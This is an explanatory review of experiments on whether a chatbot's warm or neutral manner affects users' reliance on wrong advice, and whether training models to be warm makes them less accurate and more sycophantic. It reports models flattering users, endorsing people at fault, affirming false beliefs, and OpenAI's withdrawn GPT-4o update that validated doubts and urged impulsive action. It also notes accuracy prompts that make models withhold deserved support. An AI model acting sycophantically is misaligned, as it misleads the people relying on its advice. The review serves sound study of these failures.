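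The researchers gave half of the participants a neutral chatbot and the other half a warm one. To keep the content the same, they had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral one's answers. Each of its replies opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could also message the chatbot, search the web or consult other AI systems, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

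The questions were hard because wrong answers to them were common online. One question was which non-primate animals first showed that they could recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but many sources credit Asian elephants, which passed the test in 2006. For each question, the researchers gave the chatbot the wrong answer that came up most often in search results, so participants who checked could easily find a page that confirmed the error.

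The table gives the effect of the warm manner in each of the paper's main statistical models. A positive number means the outcome occurred more often with the warm chatbot. The effects are in log-odds, so 0.7 roughly doubles the odds. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| What participants did | Effect of warmth | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
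| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | 0.72 | 0.07 to 1.37 | .030 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | 0.66 | −0.03 to 1.35 | .057 |
| Agreed with the chatbot, all questions | 0.47 | −0.06 to 1.00 | .077 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | −0.88 to 0.30 | .347 |
| Answered correctly, all questions | 0.18 | −0.11 to 0.47 | .225 |
| Sent the chatbot a message | −0.72 | −2.37 to 0.93 | .388 |
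| Visited another AI source | 0.24 | −1.27 to 1.75 | .751 |
| Visited any other website | −0.59 | −2.31 to 1.13 | .502 |

Yazan and colleagues emphasise the first row. Their estimates imply that, for an average participant on an average question, people agreed with roughly 35% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers and 53% of the warm chatbot's. That would be a large effect, but with the neutral figure held at 35%, the interval for the warm figure is wide, from 37% to 68%.

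The second row changes how the first should be read, because warmth increased agreement with right answers by almost as much as with wrong ones. The estimates are too uncertain to tell the two effects apart. The fact that one passes the .05 threshold and the other narrowly misses it is not evidence that warmth works differently on errors. The simplest reading is that the warm manner made people somewhat readier to accept whatever the chatbot told them.

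This would also explain why accuracy did not fall. The estimate for all six questions is slightly positive, as expected if extra right answers made up for extra wrong ones. Agreeing with the chatbot's error also doesn't lower accuracy when the participant would otherwise have chosen another wrong answer. Each question had four options, so a participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose one of two others.

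Outside the laboratory, whether warmth helps users would depend on how often the assistant is right. On the same rough conversion, warmth raised agreement with right answers from 75% to 85%. If these shifts held for an assistant that was right 95% of the time, its users would accept about ten more right answers and one more wrong one in every 100 answers. That could leave them worse off where a single error does serious harm, and better off otherwise. But both shifts come from difficult questions that the chatbot got wrong half the time, and people may already accept nearly everything a more accurate assistant tells them.

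### Who checked

Warmth had no detectable effect on checking, but the intervals in the last three rows of the table are wide enough to include a substantial increase or decrease. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that warmth has no effect.

The results are clearer about differences between people. Of the participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never visited one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look at other websites or consult another AI, and more likely to message the experiment's own chatbot, in effect asking the source of the answer to confirm it. This is the pattern in which engaging with the chatbot replaces checking its answers, but it followed from people's trust in chatbots rather than from the warm manner.

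People who sent the chatbot more messages, however, answered slightly more accurately, perhaps because the live model could search the web and correct the answer the researchers had planted. People who tended to consult other AI systems were also more accurate, while visiting ordinary websites was not associated with accuracy. These are correlations, and people who consult several AI systems may differ in other ways. The result for websites may be due to how the researchers chose the wrong answers for these six questions, and may not apply to web searches in general.

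### How much weight the result can bear

Yazan and colleagues kept the answers' content fixed, recorded what people did instead of asking them, and predicted beforehand that warmth would raise agreement. Their experiment also measured the outcome that matters most for over-reliance. Despite these strengths, it would be unwise to redesign an assistant based on the experiment's main result.

The warm manner had a statistically significant effect in only one of the eight models in the table. Even if it had no effect, eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time. That figure is rough because the models overlap, and chance is a less likely explanation because the researchers predicted the effect. Agreement also rose whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Still, a repeat of the experiment could easily fail to find a significant effect.

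The models also adjust for how much each person trusted chatbots, how confident they were in each answer and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. People reported all three after meeting the warm or neutral version, so warmth may have changed their answers. If a warm manner works partly by making the chatbot seem more able, the adjustment removes that part of its effect. The estimate of 0.72 might therefore be too low, or distorted in some other way. A simple comparison of how often each group agreed with the chatbot would be easier to interpret.

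One of the six questions also has a debatable answer. It asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers count 2009 (France) as correct, while the chatbot answered 2000, the year Estonia gave internet access a legal basis. They acknowledge that 2000 would be right on a slightly different reading of the question, so people who agreed with the chatbot were not clearly relying on it too much.

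The participants were also unusual, since most people who started the survey left once they learned they had to install the browser extension. Those who stayed knew the extension was recording their visits, and may have checked more than they would at home.

Perhaps the most important limit is that people found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm. Its answers contained no emojis or emotional language, yet people rated its warmth 4.78 out of 7, above the midpoint of 4. The warm version scored 5.66. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen with a chatbot that people found cold. It may also be harder than designers expect to make an assistant that users experience as neutral. Participants already found GPT-4.1's default style for factual questions friendly, possibly because a prompt, polite answer seems friendly in itself.

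### Why the outcomes can move separately

A chatbot's manner can leave trust unchanged while lengthening conversations and increasing agreement with errors, because these outcomes depend on different things. Trust depends largely on whether people think the adviser is competent and on their side. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that their human-like designs changed neither belief, and suggest that this is why trust stayed the same. Conversation length depends more on whether the conversation is pleasant and whether the chatbot keeps asking questions.

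Whether someone accepts a chatbot's wrong answer depends on what else they know. Suppose three people get the same wrong answer. The first has found a reliable source that contradicts it and will reject it however friendly the chatbot is. The second has no other information and will accept it regardless of the chatbot's manner. The third has found two websites that disagree, and a cheerful, confident-sounding reply might persuade them to accept the answer. Only the third person's answer depends on the chatbot's manner. A friendly chatbot could therefore lead one more person to the wrong answer, even if all three gave it the same trust rating they would have given a neutral version.

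Yazan and colleagues explain their result similarly. They argue that warmth nudges people towards the chatbot when sources conflict, and that people don't notice this, since only seven participants mentioned warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust the answers. Four of those seven held it against the chatbot. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers recorded which pages people visited but not what they read there, so they can't say whether warmth had more effect on people whose sources disagreed. The fact that few participants mentioned warmth is also weak evidence that it influenced them subconsciously, because each participant saw only one manner and had nothing to compare it with.

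People can also trust an adviser more without being more influenced by its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people found AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but made similar decisions about donating money whether an AI, a human or nobody advised them.

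## Does a neutral manner reduce reliance or only change its basis?

If a designer removes an assistant's warmth to make users think harder about its answers, users could still accept them for another reason. Someone who no longer feels that the assistant is on her side might start to see it as an impartial instrument. She might then trust it as much as before because of the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are accurate and unbiased.

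### Three hypotheses

Suppose researchers give people the same advice, some of it wrong, from either a warm assistant or a neutral one. The table lists three hypotheses about what the neutral manner would change.

| Hypothesis | Acceptance of wrong advice | Checking | Perceived objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction: people rely less on the neutral assistant | Falls | Rises | Changes little |
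| Substitution: people rely on it as much, but because it seems objective | Stays the same | Stays the same or falls | Rises |
| No difference: manner doesn't affect reliance | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same, or rises without affecting what people do |

Counting the wrong answers users accept can provide evidence that a neutral manner reduces reliance, but it can't show whether the manner changes the basis of reliance or makes no difference, because both predict the same count. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 users receive the same wrong answer, and 25 would accept it from any assistant because they have no other information. With a warm assistant, another 10 accept it because they feel the assistant cares about them, and 5 more because they think machines are impartial.

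| Why users accept the wrong answer | Warm | Neutral, if reduction is true | Neutral, if substitution is true | Neutral, if manner makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They have nothing else to go on | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| They feel it cares about them | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| They think it is impartial | 5 | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 32 | 40 | 40 |

Under substitution, the neutral manner loses 8 users who had responded to the warmth and gains 8 who respond to its apparent authority, so the total stays at 40. The total would also stay at 40 if manner affected nobody, so an unchanged total is not by itself evidence of an offset. Researchers would also need to show that the neutral assistant seemed more objective and that people accepted its answers for this reason. They could, for instance, give users good reason to doubt the assistant's impartiality. If that removed all the acceptance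 that rests on impartiality, the total would fall from 40 to 27 under substitution, but only to 35 if manner makes no difference.

The offset could also be partial. If the neutral manner's authority led only 4 more users to accept the error, 36 would accept it in total. A researcher would see a modest improvement and might not realise that half the benefit had disappeared.

### Bad advice in a neutral style

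Sycophantic advice is a useful test because users tend to like it and it can harm them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common it is. They selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which someone described a dispute and asked whether they had behaved badly, and forum members judged that they had. Eleven language models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of these cases on average.

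In study 2a, 804 Americans imagined that they had written one of four such posts, and read a reply from an AI. The reply either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. Its style was either warm and human-like, with emotion and informal language, or neutral and machine-like. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

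The content of the reply had a large effect. Sycophantic replies raised people's belief that they were in the right by 2.07 points (95% confidence interval 1.75 to 2.39) and lowered their willingness to make amends by 1.34 points (1.03 to 1.65). The style had no detectable effect on either rating and did not detectably change the effect of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing the style is unlikely to work as a remedy.

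That conclusion seems right for this kind of advice, although the study can't rule out a small benefit. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that a neutral style could have reduced sycophancy's effect on people's belief that they were right by nearly half a point, or as much as a fifth, without the change being detected.

Style did matter for moral trust, the researchers' term for people's trust in the adviser's integrity. Sycophantic replies raised it, but by less when the style was warm. If the statistical model used the neutral style as its baseline, as seems likely, sycophancy added about 0.6 points of moral trust in the neutral style and almost none in the warm one. The interval for the difference only just excludes zero, so the finding needs replicating. It suggests that people may see agreement as more principled when it comes without friendliness, though they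 were no more persuaded by it.

In study 2b, another 801 people read the neutral replies from study 2a, labelled as coming from either an AI or another person. Those who thought the reply came from an AI reported 1.09 points less moral trust and 0.56 points less trust in the adviser's ability, and they rated the reply as worse. Yet the label had no detectable effect on how right participants thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. Likewise, a neutral persona that lowered users' trust might still influence them just as much.

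The same study provides the most direct evidence on objectivity. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on people's belief that they were right and on their willingness to make amends when they considered the adviser more objective. Participants also often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The substitution hypothesis would predict this, since people who see an adviser as impartial have more reason to believe it when it takes their side.

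However, the researchers measured perceived objectivity rather than assigning it, so being convinced by the adviser could have led people to see it as objective. Suppose a reply tells a man that he was right to miss his sister's wedding. If it convinces him, he will probably call it fair, and if it doesn't, he may call it biased. Among people who receive a critical reply, those who call it fair will be the ones it convinced that they were wrong. Sycophancy would then appear to have a stronger effect among people who saw the adviser as objective, even if perceived objectivity had influenced nobody.

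Study 2b also used only neutral replies, so it can't show whether a neutral manner makes an adviser seem more objective, as the substitution hypothesis requires.

These disputes were imagined, but in a third experiment 800 people talked to an AI for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The sycophantic version raised their belief that they were right by 1.03 points and lowered their willingness to make amends by 0.49. The researchers did not vary the AI's style in that experiment.

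They also left out a version that took no side, because they had found that people often read such replies as implicit approval. An assistant that stops praising users but avoids judging what they did could therefore still seem to endorse it.

### Agreement that seems sincere

If a warm manner makes agreement look like flattery, a neutral manner could make the same agreement more credible. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) tested this with 224 people who discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot built on GPT-4o.

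The chatbot began with a balanced overview of self-driving cars and asked for the user's opinion. In two versions it then took the user's side, giving supporters only the benefits and sceptics only the risks. In the other two it kept presenting both. Within each pair, one version was complimentary, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and the other was neutral and professional. Participants rated the chatbot's authenticity by how artificial, insincere or eager to please it seemed. They also rated their attitude to self-driving cars before and after the conversation.

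| Chatbot | Perceived authenticity (1 to 7) | Users who kept or strengthened their opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary, moved to the user's side | 3.55 | 67.9% |
| Complimentary, stayed balanced | 4.03 | 60.4% |
| Neutral, moved to the user's side | 4.09 | 72.9% |
| Neutral, stayed balanced | 3.71 | 57.1% |

Sun and Wang report that when the chatbots moved to the user's side, people found the complimentary one less authentic and trusted it less, but found the neutral one more authentic and trusted it more. They report that perceived authenticity mediated the effect on trust, which assumes that seeming authentic made people trust the chatbot.

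Participants' comments make the explanation plausible. Twenty-six people who used the chatbot that complimented and agreed with them expressed scepticism about it, and one compared it to a "yes man". A participant who used the neutral version noticed that it was agreeing with him, as it was programmed to do, but thought this was because "I was making good points".

Praise also had an advantage, because the complimentary chatbots gave people a stronger sense of social presence (4.10 compared with 3.56 out of 7), which was associated with greater trust. Removing praise from a chatbot that agrees with its users may therefore reduce trust in some ways and increase it in others, much as in the worked example. The increase here comes from the chatbot seeming sincere, but a sincere adviser can still be biased.

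The result is fragile. Based on the published standard errors, neither gap in authenticity would be clearly distinguishable from chance on its own. Only the difference between the two gaps is (p = .033). People also rated the two manners similarly, giving the complimentary chatbots 4.97 and the neutral ones 4.81 on a seven-point scale of how encouraging, warm and complimentary they were. It would be surprising if such a small perceived difference had reversed the effect of agreement, although praise may affect people in ways their ratings don't show.

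There is even less evidence that the neutral, agreeing chatbot changed what people believed. Overall, participants' attitudes did not change detectably. The last column of the table combines people whose opinions stayed exactly the same with those whose opinions became more extreme. With roughly 56 people in each group, the five-percentage-point gap between the two agreeing chatbots amounts to about three people.

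### When the neutral assistant persuaded most

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), by the team that ran the fact-checking experiment, compared warm and neutral assistants that argue against experts. The team told 407 people in Britain about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and answered both questions again.

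The assistant always used the same prepared arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Its warm version praised the participant's questions and added emojis. The researchers also varied whether it tailored its explanations with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | People who first approved the budget and then rejected it |
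|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 41 of 68 (60%) |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 39 of 72 (54%) |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 42 of 73 (58%) |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 44 of 78 (56%) |

The neutral, untailored assistant lowered confidence in the experts most. After adjustment for differences between participants, it lowered confidence by 7.7 points more than the warm, untailored one did (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.3). If this holds elsewhere, making an assistant neutral could increase its influence, which is a stronger claim than the substitution hypothesis.

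But the advantage disappeared when the assistant tailored its explanations. The warm version then lowered confidence by 4.0 points more than the neutral one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Averaged over tailored and untailored assistants, the neutral manner's advantage was only 1.9 points, with an interval from −2.8 to 6.5. The main result therefore applies to an assistant that has no information about its user, whereas products such as ChatGPT can store details about users and use them when answering.

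Yazan and colleagues suggest that the plain assistant may have seemed cold but competent, which could help on a task that calls for accuracy. Praise may also have looked like an attempt to persuade. They tested neither explanation. The warm manner also made answers easier to read. When they adjusted for readability, the effect of warmth on the untailored assistant was smaller and no longer detectable. That doesn't show that readability caused the effect, because readability changed along with the manner.

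One of the study's two trust scales offers a rough check on whether the neutral assistant seemed more objective. Participants rated whether the assistant gave unbiased information, was honest and had integrity. The estimated effect of warmth was −0.07 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval of about −0.33 to 0.19, so a neutral manner probably raised these ratings by no more than a third of a point and may not have raised them at all. However, the scale combines impartiality with honesty, and participants answered it after making their decisions, so it could have missed a change in perceived objectivity alone.

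The decisions hardly differed. With the tailored and untailored versions combined, 57.1% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to a neutral assistant, and 57.0% did so after talking to a warm one. This result is as ambiguous as the unchanged total in the worked example. With 140 and 151 people in the two groups, the true difference could also be as large as about 11 points in either direction.

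A change in confidence does not necessarily change a decision. Someone whose confidence in the experts falls from 75 to 67 may still think the budget sensible. The neutral manner could therefore have made the arguments somewhat more convincing without causing many more people to switch from yes to no.

The experiment measured influence rather than over-reliance, because neither the experts nor the assistant had the right answer. The flood barrier was fictional, so participants couldn't look it up. They rated the neutral assistant's warmth at 4.49 out of 7, above the midpoint, compared with 5.41 for the warm version.

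### Changing the argument and changing the tone

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) also separated how an AI speaks from how it argues. They asked 240 Americans with stock market experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The figures came from real companies, with their names removed, and any ranking was defensible.

Participants then talked to an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. Afterwards, they ranked the companies again. For half of the participants, the AI related its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their age, income, household and occupation. Separately, it matched its style to the personality of half of the participants, so an extravert might get exclamation marks and emojis, and used a flat tone with the rest. The AI's recommended ranking and the evidence it drew on did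 not depend on either change.

Tailoring the arguments raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and it also moved people further towards the AI's ranking. Matching the style raised that share from 40.8% to 53.3%, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. People moved towards the AI's ranking by almost the same amount with a matched style (1.22 on the study's measure of distance) as with a flat tone (1.25). The matched style may therefore have made some people reconsider, but on average it did not bring them closer to the AI's view than a flat tone did.

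This comparison is only partly about warmth, because a style matched to a reserved person might be no warmer than the flat tone. Averaging across participants could therefore hide any effect of friendliness. Participants also noticed the tailored arguments far more than the matched style. Tailoring raised ratings of how personal the recommendations seemed by 2.2 points on a seven-point scale, while style matching raised ratings of how well the AI's communication suited them by 0.5. A stronger change of style might have had a larger effect.

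The experiment also suggests that reliance may not always rest on social trust or apparent authority. People who received tailored arguments did not rate the AI detectably higher for trustworthiness, intelligence, likeability or correctness. But they did report that it had influenced them more (5.20 compared with 4.46 out of 7), so they noticed the influence and changed their rankings anyway. They may have found the arguments relevant without thinking any better of the adviser. If so, some users would accept advice for a reason not listed in any row of the worked example, and changing the assistant's manner might not affect them.

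These results probably differ from those of the flood-barrier experiment, where tailoring made the neutral assistant less persuasive, because the two kinds of tailoring were different. An investor's age and income affect how much risk she should take, but an analogy from someone's hobby is irrelevant to whether a flood budget is too large and may distract him from the argument. Personal details probably persuade people when they provide a reason to choose one option over another.

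### How the hypotheses stand

The best evidence that a neutral manner reduces reliance is Yazan and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, in which people agreed with fewer of a neutral chatbot's wrong answers than of a warm one's. That result is uncertain, and the experiments on sycophancy and the flood barrier don't support extending it to other kinds of advice. The results may differ because the fact-checking questions were obscure, so many participants had no view of their own and had to choose between conflicting sources. Cheng and colleagues' participants read advice that judged their own behaviour, and they may have cared too much about the verdict for the tone to make a difference. A neutral manner may therefore help somewhat with factual questions, but there is little reason to expect it to protect people from advice that wrongly tells them they are right.

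Most of the results on judgements and decisions fit the hypothesis that manner makes no difference. In study 2a, the content of a reply moved people's judgements by about two points, while its style had no detectable effect. In the flood-barrier experiment, people switched sides equally often with either manner. It is reasonable to assume for now that an assistant's manner matters much less than what it says. But these experiments were not large enough to rule out small effects, which could matter for a product with a billion users. Some also compared a warm assistant with one that people still found fairly friendly, so a much colder assistant might produce a different result.

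Substitution has the weakest support as a general claim. It requires that a neutral manner makes an assistant seem more objective, and that seeming more objective makes people accept more of its advice. The only evidence here on the first step comes from the flood-barrier experiment, which found little sign of a change in how objective the assistant seemed. Study 2b provides some evidence for the second step, although the influence could run in the opposite direction.

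There is more support for a narrower version of substitution, in which a neutral manner may make an assistant's agreement with its user seem more genuine. Sun and Wang's results on authenticity and Cheng and colleagues' results on moral trust both point this way, though both are statistically weak. If they hold up, a company that removed the compliments from a sycophantic assistant but left the agreement would be removing a cue that makes some users suspicious. Neither study found that those users would then be more likely to change their minds or act on the advice, so for now this is only a risk to test for.

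### Did any study measure a shift to automation bias?

None of these studies directly measured a shift to automation bias. To do so, researchers would have to compare a warm manner with a neutral one, include wrong advice that users could have caught, record whether users checked it, and measure how objective the assistant seemed to them. The table shows which of these steps each experiment took.

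| Experiment | Compared warm and neutral manners | Gave some wrong advice | Recorded checking | Measured perceived objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking (Yazan and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Study 2a (Cheng and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, judged by the forum's verdict | No | No |
| Study 2b (Cheng and colleagues) | No, all replies were neutral | Yes, judged by the forum's verdict | No | Yes |
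| Self-driving cars (Sun and Wang) | Yes | No | No | No, measured authenticity |
| Flood barrier (Yazan and colleagues) | Yes | No, there was no right answer | No | Only as part of a trust scale |
| Stock ranking (Rahman and colleagues) | Only in part | No, there was no right answer | No | No |

The fact-checking experiment came closest to testing whether a neutral manner only changes the basis of reliance. If a neutral manner led people to trust the chatbot as an objective machine and check less, they should have visited fewer other websites with the neutral chatbot than with the warm one. But the experiment's estimates of checking were too imprecise to show whether they did.

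## Does training a model to be warm change the advice it gives?

In Yazan and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the warm chatbot reworded the neutral one's answers, so both gave the same advice in different tones. Training a model to be warm may also change its advice, because training adjusts the internal settings that determine both what the model says and how it says it.

### Making five models warmer

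Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* by fine-tuning GPT-4o and four openly available models: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on new examples.

The researchers began with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They told GPT-4o to rewrite every reply to sound warmer while keeping its meaning and facts the same, and checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals. They then trained each model on the warmer conversations. The warmth of its replies rose sharply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each model after two passes with its original version. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

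Both versions answered, in their own words, 500 general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA), 500 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 500 medical questions (MedQA) and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o marked the answers against a key. One question was whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. According to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, an original model replied that he killed himself in Berlin, while its warm version invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and said that declassified documents supported the claim.

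The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tests. Warmth training raised them by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.4 percentage points. Ibrahim and colleagues also report an average relative increase of 60%, which is larger because some of the original error rates were low; a rise from 5% to 10%, for example, is a relative increase of 100%.

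The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 percentage points, which is well above these averages and seems to describe the worst cases. An earlier version, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, includes results for each model. On plain questions, the rise was 0.2 points for Llama-8b, 4.1 for GPT-4o and 15.1 for Mistral-Small. The largest rise was 27.5 points, for Qwen-32b when the user was both sad and mistaken.

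### Mistaken users and sad users

To measure sycophancy, the researchers added a wrong belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate on these questions was 11 percentage points higher than the original models'. The researchers also report that warm models were about 40% more likely, in relative terms, to affirm wrong beliefs. In the 2025 version, the average error rate on these questions across models and contexts was about 24% for the original models and about 35% for the warm ones.

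The warm models were more sycophantic, but most of that gap seems to come from their being less accurate in general. Their error rate was 7.6 points higher even when the user stated no belief, and a wrong belief added another 3.4 points.

The gap between warm and original models also varied with the emotion users expressed. It grew from 7.4 to 11.9 percentage points when a message included a sentence such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately." Anger and happiness made no clear difference, and the gap shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

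The effect of sadness varied by model, however. For questions without a stated belief, sadness widened the gap in both Llama models and in Qwen-32b, but narrowed it from 15.1 to 9.2 points in Mistral-Small and from 4.1 to 2.3 in GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the only one of the five models used in a major commercial assistant, so it is risky to assume that a warm commercial model does worst with sad users.

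### Is warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the new examples contain, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

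Refusals could have distorted the comparison, because the researchers excluded them from every test except the one on disinformation. The original Llama models refused about 5% of the medical prompts and the warm versions almost none, so the warm versions may have attempted harder questions. But even if they got all of those questions wrong, their medical error rates would rise by less than five points. The other three models showed no such drop in refusals.

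In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the models to be cold, using the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. These cold models had lower error rates than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions tested. The cold models had also been fine-tuned, so fine-tuning alone can't explain why the warm ones got worse. However, the researchers acknowledge that the two sets of replies may have differed in more than warmth.

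The researchers also tried asking for warmth without training, using the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than it did with training. With no added context, the warm prompt lowered Qwen-32b's accuracy by 4.1 points, or by 9.3 if the user stated a wrong belief. It raised Llama-70b's accuracy by 4.4 points but barely changed it when the user stated a wrong belief.

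### A challenge from smaller models

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the cold models were not the right comparison. They instead compared models trained on warm rewrites with copies trained on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. They used three models of about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

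Training on the unaltered conversations lowered accuracy as much as training on the warm ones. Llama's accuracy on the misconception questions, for instance, fell by 9 points with either. Averaged over the three models, the copies trained on warm conversations scored within about a point of those trained on unaltered ones on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem was a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

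That explanation fits the results of Shi and colleagues better than it fits the original study. They trained on 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many as the original study, and used only small models, which may forget more. If fine-tuning alone had caused the losses in the original study's larger models, the cold versions should have suffered too. Shi and colleagues also made the misconception and medical questions multiple choice, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had models answer freely. The warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' study did not generally lose accuracy on multiple-choice questions either. A model may still pick the right answer from a list after it has stopped stating that answer plainly to users.

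Shi and colleagues' second experiment is some evidence against their title. They trained the same three models on 4,803 examples chosen to match the tests. When every reply was warm, accuracy on most tests held up, but scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points on a test of honesty under pressure, which checks whether a model contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Warmth may not be the whole cause, because this time there was no copy trained on unaltered replies. Neither experiment settles the matter for large models, because neither compared a large model trained on the unaltered replies with a warm one.

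### Would a colder model be more accurate?

Cold training is the most direct evidence on this question, and its effect differed between models. Llama-70b's accuracy on plain questions rose from 78.3% to 85.4%, while Qwen-32b's fell from 82.6% to 81.4%. GPT-4o also stayed close to its original accuracy. Across conditions, the change in error rate ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease.

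Cold training didn't reliably reduce sycophancy either. When users stated a wrong belief, Llama-70b's accuracy rose by 5.9 points, but Qwen-32b's only went from 78.8% to 78.9%. So making an ordinary assistant colder would probably leave its accuracy about the same, with some chance of a gain. There is stronger evidence against adding a lot of warmth than for removing the warmth an assistant already has.

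Ibrahim similarly told PsyPost that she didn't think people should ask for colder chatbots, but that the warmer-feeling answer "isn't necessarily the more accurate one."

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

An update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT changed the model's advice as well as its tone. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

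OpenAI's checks before release largely missed the change in advice. Some expert testers worried about the model's tone and style, and some felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test that measured it. Other evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

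Ibrahim and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that the trade-off between warmth and accuracy already affects real products. The evidence is weak, because OpenAI doesn't say that it trained the model to be warmer. The company had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreement. Its account includes no measurements that separate the effect of tone from the effect of agreement. The account does show that a company can notice a change in its model's tone and still miss a change in what the model tells people.

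### Training on approval

A later experiment supports the idea that approval, rather than warmth, can produce the agreement. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on conversations with simulated users and rewarded it according to how those users felt afterwards. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of these users from none to half.

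They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used, half of them written by people the forum had judged to be at fault. Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the people at fault. After training without validation-seekers, it endorsed 34–36%, so rewarding the model for making users feel better did not by itself make it more agreeable. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised the endorsement rate by 3 to 4 points.

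The trained model could still tell who was at fault about as well as before, but it sided more readily with everyone, including people who were in the right. Its endorsement of people at fault rose almost as much when they asked it to say if they were wrong (11 points) as when they didn't (13 points). A measure that mainly picks up emotional warmth hardly rose in any of the trained versions and fell in some, so taking the warmth out of such a model's wording would not fix the problem. These results come mostly from one small model and one simulator, but they match OpenAI's suspicion about user ratings.

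### Keeping the warmth and the accuracy

One proposed remedy is to vary the tone by task. Shi and colleagues trained models to be direct about mathematics, professional about medicine, firm with users who were wrong and warm with people who needed emotional support. On the honesty test, these models scored 15, 29 and 7 points higher than the ones trained to be warm in every task. But GPT-4o wrote the two sets of training replies separately, so they may have differed in substance as well as tone.

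The approach left much of the sycophancy in place. Llama resisted agreeing with users' stated opinions 9.6% of the time, up from 3.7%, so it still agreed in over 90% of cases. Its score for writing computer code also fell by 11 points.

Prompts can reduce sycophancy in newer models, but they can also make a model withhold support that the user deserves. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with and without an instruction to put accuracy first. The instruction reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made most of them more likely to withhold validation when it was warranted. About half of these new failures were severe. In a smaller test of four assistants, two still showed this side effect when the prompt explicitly allowed warmth.

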